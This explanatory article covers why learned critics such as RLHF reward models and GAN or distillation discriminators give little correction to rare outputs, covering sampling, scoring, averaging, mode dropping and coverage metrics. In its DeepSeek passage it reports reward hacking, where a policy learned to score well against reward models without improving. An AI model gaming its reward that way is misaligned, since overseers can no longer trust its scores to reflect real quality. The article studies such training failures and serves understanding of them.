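# Rare behaviors that learned reward models and discriminators fail to penalize

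## How a learned critic trains a model, and why rare outputs get little correction

Developers train many AI systems, including image generators and chatbots, using a second model that scores their outputs. A critic is a learned model whose scores help train another model. (In reinforcement learning textbooks, the word also has a narrower meaning, a model that predicts average reward.) Critics are useful when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a realistic face or a helpful answer to a medical question. A neural network can learn from examples to approximate people's judgments of both.

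Training with a learned critic mostly corrects what a system does often. A behavior that occurs once in a million outputs has almost no influence on the training, however much harm it causes, so it can persist nearly unchanged.

A chatbot that usually answers medical questions well might, about once in a million answers, tell a patient to combine two drugs that together stop the patient's breathing. Over a billion answers, it would do this about a thousand times. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deployed model may face billions of queries, so even a failure this rare is a large risk.

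### Policies, discriminators and reward models

The model being trained is called the policy. For a given prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs and answers by drawing from it. A language model draws one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In image generation, researchers call the policy a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture.

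A discriminator is a critic that learns to tell real examples from the policy's outputs. It comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator and a discriminator train in alternation. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, set out the standard objective. The discriminator D maps an image x to a number between 0 and 1. Its training raises the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones, and the generator's training lowers the same quantity. If D could be any function whatever, the best choice would be

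D(x) = P_data(x) / (P_data(x) + P_generator(x)),

which is the probability that x is real when half of all the images are real.

A reward model learns from human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the procedure, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers first wrote example answers, and the language model, called the policy, learned to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model r learned from the resulting pairs by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A difference in reward is therefore a log-odds, so a gap of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. Finally, reinforcement learning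 trained the policy to produce answers with high reward, subject to a KL penalty that grew as its output distribution moved away from that of the model it started from.

The two sorts of critic have become harder to tell apart. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a student model to imitate a teacher whose answers are available but whose probabilities are not. The discriminator learns from pairs, with the same kind of loss as a reward model, to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and its score then serves as the reward. Unlike a reward model's score, though, this one is not meant to reflect what people prefer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for an answer divided by the student's, plus a constant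 for each prompt. If the teacher also gave the lethal advice once in a million answers, the ratio would be one and the ideal discriminator would not penalize it.

### From a score to a correction

With images, the critic's score reaches the generator by backpropagation. The discriminator is a differentiable function of the pixels, and the pixels are a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the chain rule gives the change in weights that would raise the score. But a correct score does not guarantee a useful gradient. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. They prove that when real and generated images barely overlap, a perfect discriminator's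 score is constant around almost every image. A fake and all slightly altered versions of it score 0, so the generator gets no gradient to improve it.

The critic's gradient cannot pass back through sampled text, because tokens are discrete and sampling them is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for that gradient. The policy samples answers, the critic scores them, and the update changes each sampled answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, usually an average reward.

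How hard does this push on any one answer? Suppose the policy chooses among a finite list of complete answers, each with its own adjustable number θ(a), called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: p(a) is exp θ(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all answers. Raising θ(a) by a small amount δ raises p(a) by p(a)(1 − p(a))δ and lowers every other p(b) by p(a)p(b)δ. Multiply each change by the corresponding reward, add them up, and the gradient of the average reward with respect to θ(a) is

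p(a) × (r(a) − average r).

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* on this expression. The bracket measures how bad the answer is, and the factor in front measures how common it is. If the chatbot had only two answers, one safe and one lethal, the downward push on the lethal answer's logit would be 250,000 times as strong when the chatbot gave that answer half the time as when it gave it one time in a million.

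### Two opposite errors

A policy may fail to produce good rare outputs or keep producing bad rare ones, and people often confuse these two problems.

Arjovsky and Bottou draw this distinction for image generators. A generator that gives some images less probability than they have in the data is leaving something out, which is called mode dropping. If it gives images more probability than they have in the data, it is making pictures that look fake. In the medical case, suppose that doctors recognize a disease in one consultation out of 10,000. A chatbot that never mentions the disease has dropped a rare good output. The lethal drug advice is a rare bad output, which the policy produces with small probability but should never produce.

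The two also differ in whether the critic can score them. It can score a lethal answer when the model gives one, but a missing diagnosis is absent from all the answers, and no single answer shows the omission. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2016) explains mode dropping partly in this way. The generator rarely produces samples near a missing mode, so it gets few examples from which to improve there.

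### Sampling, judging and averaging

The critic can directly remove the lethal answer only if the model produces it during training, the critic scores it as bad, and the score carries enough weight to change the model.

A sampling failure occurs when training almost never draws the bad output. An event of probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Policies commonly train on batches of a few hundred answers. In a batch of 512, an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about 5 percent of the time, and the lethal answer, with a probability of one in a million, appears in roughly one batch out of 2,000. Whole training runs are also too short to make such an answer likely to appear. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 sampled answers. A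 one-in-a-million answer has a 23 percent chance of appearing at least once in that many samples.

The number of answers that learned critics score in training has not necessarily grown since 2022. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a final stage of 1,700 training steps that uses preference-based rewards only in the last 400. At 512 answers a step, those 400 steps produce about 205,000 answers, which gives a 19 percent chance of drawing the lethal answer even if all of the prompts were suitable. A developer cannot simply train for longer to raise that chance. DeepSeek kept this part of training short because longer training against the reward models led to reward hacking, meaning that the policy found ways to score well without being better.

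Sampling in the same stage used a temperature of 0.7, which divides the logits by 0.7 before the softmax and makes unlikely tokens even less likely. If a single token decides between the safe and the lethal answer, a lethal answer with a one-in-a-million chance at temperature 1 has about a one-in-370-million chance during training. The chance is one in a million again when a user runs the finished model at temperature 1.

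If training does draw a lethal answer, the critic may still score it as acceptable, which is a judging failure. This can happen with a very rare answer because the critic's training data may contain no examples of it. InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,000 prompts with at most nine answers each, or fewer than 300,000 answers. If those answers came from a policy like the chatbot's, the odds are about three to one that no labeler ranked a lethal one. The labelers also had instructions to put helpfulness first when they ranked training data, and a confident, specific, wrong answer can look very helpful.

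DeepSeek added a separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. This is a better way to find dangerous text than waiting for it to occur. But each general prompt was in either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scored the answer. An everyday question about two prescriptions could well be in the helpfulness set, so the safety model would not score the answer.

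Discriminators have an intermittent version of this problem because they keep training on the policy's latest outputs. Ma and colleagues give a small example with three kinds of answer: a correct one, a hallucinated one and an unhelpful refusal. If an update moves the policy from hallucinating to refusing, the discriminator then learns a lot about refusals and little about hallucinations, although the policy may well hallucinate again. To counter this, they fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. This helps only with failures that have been sampled at least once during training.

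Averaging can leave a rare failure with little correction even when the critic scores it correctly. Suppose a critic scores an ordinary answer at 1 and a lethal answer, which appears about once in a million outputs, at −100. Replacing every lethal answer with an ordinary one would raise the average reward by about 0.0001. A slight improvement in style that adds 0.001 to the score of every answer would raise the average ten times as much.

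Some widely used algorithms cancel most of the effect of a larger penalty. The method behind *DeepSeek-R1* draws 16 answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 15 answers score 1 and one lethal answer scores lower, the lethal answer's adjusted score is −√15, or about −3.9. This is true whether the critic gave it 0, −100 or −1,000,000, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between its score and the others. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, none of them produces any correction.

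### Why the probability falls only as 1/t

The gradient formula also says how fast a rare bad output disappears when everything else goes right. Go back to the chatbot with two answers. Let p be the probability of the lethal one, Δ the gap in reward between the safe and the lethal answer, and η the learning rate. The average reward lies pΔ below the safe answer's reward, so the formula gives −p(1 − p)Δ for the lethal logit and the same amount with a plus sign for the safe one. In each step the difference between the two logits moves by 2ηΔp(1 − p). A change in that difference moves p by a further factor of p(1 − p). For small p, then,

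dp/dt ≈ −2ηΔp², and so 1/p(t) ≈ 1/p(0) + 2ηΔt.

One factor of p is there because the policy seldom gives the answer, and the other because a given change in the logit makes little absolute difference to a tiny probability. As a result, p falls in proportion to 1/t. In units where 2ηΔ is 1, the reciprocal of p grows by one per step, so p takes 900 steps to fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and nine million to fall from one in a million to one in ten million. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, using rule-based rewards. A run of that length would lower a lethal probability of one in a million by about 1 percent.

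Mei and colleagues prove the general version. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best possible average reward after t steps shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. After enough steps, it also cannot be smaller than Δ²/(6t), where Δ here is the gap between the best answer and the runner-up. Their theorems assume exact gradients, which is equivalent to having infinitely many samples. The 1/t rate therefore reflects the averaging failure alone, since sampling and judging are both assumed to be perfect.

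They also assume a separate logit for every option, which no language model has, so the law is better read as a description of training's direct push on each option than as a forecast for a real chatbot. Another exception is an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. Convergence then becomes exponential, but to a policy that keeps every answer's probability above zero. The guaranteed speed is proportional to the smallest probability in the list, so it is very slow when that probability is one in a million.

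A KL penalty also leaves every answer some probability, but too little to matter here. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), up to rescaling, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so a reward gap of 1 would cut the lethal answer's probability relative to the better answer's by a factor of e^50. But it is hard to reach this policy through training.

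### What an ideal critic would charge for one bad answer

Training on a measure of the distance between policy and data, instead of on average reward, can still give rare outputs little weight. Suppose the chatbot matches careful human doctors exactly, except that with probability ε it gives an answer that the doctors never give. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, rises from 0 to ε. Training a generator against an ideal discriminator of the original GAN type amounts to minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the even mixture of the two. The doctors' distribution diverges from the mixture by about ε/2 and the chatbot's by about ε ln 2 − ε/2, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of these, is about (ε/2) ln 2, or 0.35ε.

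The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the direction. KL from policy to data averages log(policy probability / data probability) over the policy's outputs, so it is infinite if the policy can produce even one output that has no probability in the data. KL from data to policy averages over the data, where the lethal answer never occurs, so that answer increases the divergence only by taking probability from the other answers.

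| Measure | Policy adds an output of probability ε that the data never contain | Policy drops an output that has probability ε in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε | ε |
| Jensen-Shannon | about 0.35ε | about 0.35ε |
| KL from data to policy | about ε | infinite |
| KL from policy to data | infinite | about ε |

One measure, then, allows no bad outputs, however rare, but barely penalizes the loss of rare good ones. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which is how language models first learn from text, minimizes the other KL divergence and has the opposite bias. But the choice of measure alone does not determine what a real system does. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an early guide to GANs, notes evidence that something other than the divergence causes their mode collapse, an extreme form of mode dropping.

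The KL penalty in RLHF offers no protection here, although it resembles the strict measure in the last row because it runs from the policy to the reference. The reference is the original model, not a set of careful doctors. If the original model also gave the lethal answer once in a million times, the ratio is one and the penalty is zero.

### Why finite samples cannot deliver the infinite penalty

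A developer who wanted the infinite penalty would need to know that the data give the lethal answer a probability of exactly zero, which samples cannot show. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider someone who knows one distribution completely and has N samples from the other, roughly the position of a developer who has the policy and a set of real answers. They prove that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can reliably certify a KL divergence from policy to data above ln N.

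Their proof replaces a fraction 1/N of the data distribution with the policy's own outputs. Every output then has at least 1/N of the probability under the new distribution that it has under the policy, so the true KL is at most ln N. But N samples from the new distribution include none from the policy's share at least a quarter of the time, and about 37 percent of the time when N is large. Those samples can't be distinguished from samples of the original data, so a valid estimate has to allow for both distributions.

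Ma and colleagues used 192,014 teacher answers. The logarithm of that number is about 12, which is far from infinity. The lethal answer is a worse case, because its absence from those answers is quite compatible with the teacher's true rate being five in a million, which is higher than the chatbot's own rate. The counts alone therefore provide no evidence that the chatbot gives the lethal answer more often than the teacher does.

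Arora and colleagues object more broadly that GAN training can be read as minimizing a divergence only if the discriminator is unlimited and the number of samples is very large, and neither is true in practice. They show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a high-dimensional normal distribution and a finite sample from it is as large as possible, while a discriminator of bounded size can make the opposite error and fail to separate distributions that are far apart. A real critic that scores the lethal advice low does so mainly because the advice resembles other text it learned to score low, rather than because of how often the advice itself appeared.

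### What works in the trainer's favor

The arithmetic so far covers direct correction, but Zhao and colleagues describe two indirect ways an answer can become less likely even if training never samples it.

One way training can make a rare bad answer less likely without sampling it is by raising the probability of the good answers it does sample. Probabilities sum to one, so the remaining answers must together lose probability. This effect doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If training leaves the logits of two rare answers unchanged, the softmax shrinks both probabilities by the same factor. Lethal advice and the correct diagnosis of an uncommon disease both become less likely, so a trainer who relies on this effect to remove rare bad outputs also suppresses rare good ones.

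Generalization is the more powerful way to correct rare outputs. A language model has no separate logit for each complete answer. It produces all answers with the same weights, so an update that makes one dangerous answer less likely usually does the same for similar ones. Suppose the chatbot recommends drug combinations that are unwise but not lethal once in a hundred answers. A batch of 512 then contains about five of these, and correcting them may well make the lethal recommendation less likely too, even if training never samples it. This is probably the main reason RLHF works as well as it does on dangerous requests. But generalization can also make a lethal answer more likely, if it is written in the same calm and specific prose as the good answers that training rewards.

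Experiments so far have given mixed results on how far generalization reaches. In a small language-model experiment by Zhao and colleagues, standard training lowered the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then hardly at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) credits alignment training with a large reduction in harmful outputs and presents a method for measuring those that remain, at rates of around one in 10,000.

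## Image generators that leave out rare content

An image generator can make convincing pictures and still omit much of what its training photographs contain. For example, a model of church exteriors may draw walls and towers well but almost never draw a person standing outside. This loss of good outputs is called mode dropping, and GAN researchers have a theorem about it and several ways to measure it.

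If a GAN's images followed exactly the same distribution as real ones, the best discriminator would give every image a score of 1/2. Training therefore looks finished when the discriminator does no better than chance. Arora and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the generator has learned only a tiny part of the data.

### A finite set of images can pass for the whole distribution

By the theorem, if the discriminator has n adjustable parameters, a generator with only about n log n / ε² different images, ignoring constants, can bring the GAN objective within ε of its optimum, whatever the real distribution is. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.4 billion images. Far more photographs of faces are possible, because hair, expression, pose, lighting and background can all vary separately.

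The proof uses a generator that produces only m images, drawn at random from the real distribution, each equally often. For any one discriminator, the average score over these m images is probably close to the average over all real images, just as a poll of a few thousand voters is usually close to the national result. The chance of a large discrepancy falls exponentially as m grows.

A discriminator with n parameters has infinitely many possible settings, but a slight change in the parameters changes its scores only slightly, so a finite grid of settings can approximate all of them. The logarithm of the number of grid points grows roughly as n log n. Once m is a large enough multiple of n log n / ε², it is very unlikely that any discriminator on the grid has a discrepancy larger than ε. No discriminator with n parameters can then distinguish the m images from the full distribution.

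More training photographs would not help, because the discriminator's size sets the limit. A check for memorized photographs would not reveal the problem either, since the m images need not include any from the training set.

The theorem proves that such a generator exists, but not that training will find it. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves a seemingly contrary result, that whenever two distributions differ, some discriminator with even a single neuron gives them different average scores. But the difference in scores can be tiny even when the distributions are very different, and real training always stops at some small difference.

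Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, proposed designing the discriminator for a particular family of generators, so that it needs to recognize only the errors those generators can make. They proved that, for certain invertible generators, a discriminator needs only one more layer than the generator. If its average scores for real and generated data are close, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions must also be small. This is the minimum average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They suspect that real GANs lack diversity because of poor optimization, not because their discriminators are too small.

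Their guarantee is weak for rare content, though. Suppose a generator drops content that has a probability of one in 10,000, and that probability mass moves a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is then only 0.0001, and the theorem guarantees a difference in scores proportional to its square, or about one in 100 million before multiplying by constants.

### Estimating diversity from duplicates

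*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to test whether real GANs have this problem. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Similarly, if a generator produces N images equally often, a sample of s images contains a duplicate with probability about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). If samples of size s often contain duplicates, the generator probably has no more than about s² distinct images.

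Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. Software selected the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and the researchers checked those pairs by eye. They first tested DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Samples of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the model could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorized its data.

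A second system, ALI, also trains an encoder, a network that turns images back into the generator's input numbers. It needed samples of about 1,000 faces, which suggests that it can produce about a million distinct ones. These estimates are rough. Arora, Risteski and Zhang published a revised version of the study as *Do GANs learn the distribution?*. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives the study's estimates as 640,000 and one million. An encoder does not remove the theoretical problem either. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that such systems can also come close to their optimum while generating only a moderate number of distinct images and using an encoder that extracts little more than noise.

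A few very common images can easily distort the test's result. A generator that produced one picture 10 percent of the time would probably show duplicates in a sample of 20, even if its other pictures never repeated. Something like this happened with a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A sample of generated airplanes had to include 500 images to have a better than even chance of containing a duplicate, but a sample of automobiles needed only 50, and one car came up especially often. The test therefore measures repetition among common outputs, and a generator could pass it while omitting every rare kind of image.

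Arora and Zhang also varied the discriminator's size while keeping the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to that size and then leveled off. This growth fits the theorem, although they call the experiment a crude first test. The amounts fit less well, because the theorem's figure for a million parameters at ε = 0.1 is 1.4 billion images, almost 9,000 times the 160,000 faces estimated for DCGAN. Discriminator size is probably not the only cause of the limited diversity, and poor optimization, which Bai and colleagues suspect, may also contribute.

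### Objects that vanish from the scene

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined which kinds of object are missing from generated images, which counting duplicates does not show. The study ran a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, then compared how much area each kind covered. A GAN trained on images of churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

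They summed up the differences in a Fréchet Segmentation Distance,

‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^(1/2)),

where μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts for each kind of object in generated and training images, Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those counts, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A distance of zero means that the averages and covariances match. For generators trained on bedrooms, the distances were:

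| Images compared with real bedrooms | Fréchet Segmentation Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The measure fell sharply from WGAN-GP to StyleGAN, which supports the view that better architectures reduce mode dropping, but StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. The measure is also of little use for very rare content. An object that occurs in one out of 10,000 photographs appears about once in each sample of 10,000, so its absence from the generated images would be almost no evidence that the generator leaves it out.

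Objects also disappear for reasons other than rarity. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator left people out more. Bau and colleagues think GANs skip things that are hard to draw.

To see what happens to an object that the generator leaves out, the researchers tried to make it reproduce real photographs containing that object. They first searched for the right input numbers, but the search got stuck because the generator, a Progressive GAN, has 15 layers. They then skipped the first few layers and searched for values to feed directly into the later ones. The later layers can draw everything the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an image, neither can the whole generator. This method reproduced the generator's own images with an accuracy above 99 percent, so when it fails on a photograph, the generator is probably at fault rather than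 the search. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the search stayed close to values that the early layers would produce.

In these reconstructions, the generator drew the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than blurring or deforming the missing people. A discriminator would find this omission very hard to correct because the discriminator scores one image at a time, and an empty churchyard is a realistic picture.

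### Why omissions cost so little, and what reduces them

Che and colleagues describe a second cause of mode dropping besides the shortage of samples near a missing mode. A discriminator that separates real from generated images almost perfectly gives all real images scores near 1, including the kinds that the generator already draws. Its scores therefore don't push the generator from a common kind of image toward a missing one. Large modes also attract more of the generator's output because more of it starts near them.

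The choice of loss also affects whether a generator leaves out rare content. Most GANs train the generator to minimize −log D(x), because the original loss often gives it almost no gradient. Li and Malik (2018) explain in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that, with an ideal discriminator, this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from generator to data, minus a bounded quantity. This KL divergence penalizes the generator heavily for producing implausible images but only mildly for leaving out real ones.

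Che and colleagues reduced mode dropping by training the generator to rebuild real images. An encoder converts each image into numbers, which the generator uses as input to produce a copy. Training penalizes copies that differ from the original or receive low discriminator scores. Rare kinds of images are therefore used in training as often as they occur in the data, even if the generator hardly ever produces them from random input.

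Tests of this method used images of three-digit numbers, with some of the 1,000 possible values made rarer than others. The average number of missing values fell from 204.7 to 32.1 in one test and from 89.3 to 31.6 in another. On faces, even the best version missed some photographs, including one with a kind of cap that is rare in the training set.

A newer remedy changes the loss. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the classic loss trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones, so the generator can do well by moving all its images just past one part of the boundary. A relativistic loss instead uses the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real image paired with it. This keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't succeed by gathering its output in one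 place.

They compared the two losses on a similar set of 1,000 three-digit combinations, using the same small network and the same penalties to stabilize training. The network produced 693 of the combinations with the classic loss and all 1,000 with the relativistic loss. Their full model also produced all 1,000, while StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN, produced 940.

This is good evidence that the loss causes much of the mode dropping, because only the loss differed between the first two runs. But each combination made up a thousandth of the data, so the result is weak evidence about content that occurs once in a million images. Recall measures how much of the real variety a generator covers. On photographs, the new model's recall was still similar to or slightly lower than that of diffusion models.

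### Fast diffusion models also lose variety

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A high-quality image may take 50 steps, so developers often train a faster student model to do the same work in four or fewer. This process, called distillation, still commonly uses discriminators.

Distribution matching distillation (DMD), a widely used method, minimizes the KL divergence from the student to the slower teacher. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains that training computes this loss only on the student's own images, so no gradient brings back a kind of image that the student has stopped producing. A later version, DMD2, adds a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones, but this only partly solves the problem.

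Tests that generate one image for each prompt don't reveal the loss of rare content. Suppose one model draws each prompt correctly half the time, and another always succeeds on 60 percent of prompts and always fails on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the second model looks better, at 60 percent against 50. With ten attempts, the first succeeds at least once on 99.9 percent of prompts, while the second stays at 60 percent.

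Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, applied this idea to five students and their teachers on four benchmarks, with 256 images for each prompt. Every student did better than its teacher with one attempt, but the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, the teacher Z-Image failed all 256 attempts on 1.1 percent of prompts, while its student Z-Image-Turbo failed all 256 on 16.8 percent.

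An automatic grader that sometimes accepts wrong images could distort these results, since more attempts bring more chances of a mistake. Wang and colleagues checked for this by grading images against the wrong prompts. On the benchmark used for Z-Image, the grader accepted one of 3,200 mismatched images, far too few to explain the gap. The teachers also kept their lead, with one small exception, when a prompt needed two successes instead of one.

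The five students differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot tell which part of their training caused the loss. For that, the researchers trained students of the same design from one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, and changed only the loss:

| Training loss | Result compared with the teacher |
|---|---|
| DMD2: distribution matching and a discriminator | Ahead with few attempts, behind with many |
| ADD: a discriminator without distribution matching | Ahead up to 16 attempts, behind at 32 and 64 |
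| MeanFlow: imitation of the teacher's path from noise to image | Ahead at every number of attempts, up to 64 |

The ADD result matters most here because it shows a loss of variety with a discriminator and without DMD's divergence. However, it comes from a single teacher, and other work finds that a discriminator can help. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) reports that adding a discriminator to DMD sometimes increases variety. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) replaces DMD's divergence with a learned discriminator because the divergence tends to concentrate on the most common kinds of image.

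These findings are compatible, because a discriminator trained on real photographs can restore some of the content that DMD drops and still preserve less than direct imitation of the teacher does.

The missing variety may also be easier to recover than in the older GANs. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) replaced only the first of a student's four steps with the teacher's version, and most of the variety came back. The later steps could evidently still produce much of what the student had left out, whereas the later layers of the church generator apparently could not produce the missing people. A small correction to the first step, trained on 8,000 pairs of prompts and noise, also restored much of the variety and needed no discriminator.

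### Bad images that training left in place

GANs can also keep producing images that are plainly wrong. When Arora and Zhang ran their duplicate test on a DCGAN trained on about three million bedroom photographs, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same pattern of noise. They found 43 such images in a sample of 900, or about 5 percent.

A training batch of 128 would contain about six of these images, so the discriminator would have scored such images often. Perhaps it scored them too high. Che and colleagues show images, generated by a DCGAN trained on faces, that received a score of 1.0, and argue that a discriminator's scores can peak in the wrong places. Or perhaps it scored them correctly but gave the generator no useful gradient, as Arjovsky and Bottou found for discriminators that are too accurate. Arora and Zhang do not report the scores, so their experiment cannot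 distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the 43 images are a reason not to rely on the ideal theory, in which the usual GAN loss penalizes implausible images most.

The size of the discriminator hardly matters when a fault is very rare. Suppose a generator matches the data perfectly except for one terrible image in a million. If scores run from 0 to 1, that image can change the average score by at most one millionth, even if the discriminator recognizes it every time. The theorem of Arora and colleagues concerns omitted content instead. The generator in their proof makes no bad images, because it produces only real ones, but it leaves out almost all the rest.

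Mode dropping is therefore poor evidence that a generator also keeps bad outputs, and one error can become less common as the other becomes more common. The distilled students produced fewer failed images on average than their teachers, but left more prompts without a single success. Li and Malik warn that improving image quality may reduce variety, and restoring variety can likewise reduce quality. The test with many attempts would not reveal a rare bad image either, because a prompt passes if one of its 256 images succeeds, however bad the other 255 are.

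The remedies for mode dropping do not work for rare bad outputs, because they all depend on a source that contains what the generator left out. The encoder starts from real photographs, the relativistic loss pairs each generated image with a real one, and MeanFlow follows a teacher that still has the missing variety. Real photographs do not contain a generator's own faults, so the discriminator can learn about a fault only when the generator produces it. To train against a fault that appears once in a million images, a developer would need to search for it or make examples of it.

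## Metrics of coverage and the faults they cannot see

Researchers usually judge an image generator by metrics computed from a sample of its output. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of image features in generated and real images. Because FID is a single number, it cannot show whether a generator makes bad images or leaves out good ones. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared photographs from five classes with two other sets, one missing a class and one with an extra class. The two sets got similar FIDs.

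They proposed two numbers instead. Precision is meant to catch bad outputs, and recall is meant to catch omissions.

### Precision and recall

Let P be the distribution of real images and Q the distribution of generated ones. The support of a distribution, written supp, is the set of outputs that have a probability above zero. In their simplest form,

precision = Q(supp P) and recall = P(supp Q).

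Precision is the probability that a generated image could have come from the real data, and recall is the probability that a real image could have come from the generator. If a generator matches the data except that it produces a terrible image with probability ε, its precision is 1 − ε and its recall is 1. If it instead omits content that has probability ε in the data, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1 − ε.

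As *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) points out, these definitions ignore how much probability each output gets. A generator that draws people outside churches at a thousandth of the right rate still has a recall of 1. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore defined a whole curve of values. Q has precision α at recall β if the two distributions share a component μ such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q.

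Here ν_P is the part of the data that the generator misses, and ν_Q is the part of its output that does not belong. For each λ above zero, the best attainable pair is

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and β(λ) = α(λ)/λ,

where the sum runs over all outputs x. The largest α on the curve is Q(supp P) and the largest β is P(supp Q). At λ = 1, both equal one minus the total variation distance, so a fault of probability ε again costs only ε.

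To estimate the curve, Sajjadi and colleagues sorted real and generated images together into 20 clusters and compared the number of real and generated images in each. A cluster holds 5 percent of the images on average. An image with a very rare fault will usually end up in a cluster full of ordinary images, where it has almost no effect on the counts.

### Nearest-neighbor versions

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replaced the clusters with balls. A trained classifier network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Around each real image X_i they drew a ball B(X_i) that reaches to its kth nearest neighbor among the other real images, and they did the same for each generated image Y_j among the generated ones. With N real and M generated images,

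precision = (1/M) Σ_j 1[Y_j lies in some B(X_i)],

recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[X_i lies in some B(Y_j)],

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn around the generated images. Each ball extends to one of its image's nearest generated neighbors, so an isolated image gets a huge ball that can cover many real images. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, separated StyleGAN's most isolated images, which had more distortions, from the rest. Adding them back raised recall by more than 11 percent for faces and more than 15 percent for bedrooms, so the generator's worst images made it look more varied.

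Their own two metrics use only the balls around real images:

density = (1/kM) Σ_j (number of balls B(X_i) that contain Y_j),

coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[B(X_i) contains some Y_j].

Density replaces precision for detecting bad outputs, and coverage replaces recall for detecting omissions. The same isolated images raised coverage by less than 2 percent.

Naeem and colleagues also calculated the scores to expect from a perfect generator. Its expected density is exactly 1. A real image's ball contains no generated image only if its k nearest neighbors, among real and generated images together, are all real. With equal numbers of each, the chance of this is about 1 in 2^k, so expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2^k. For k = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind, it is 0.969.

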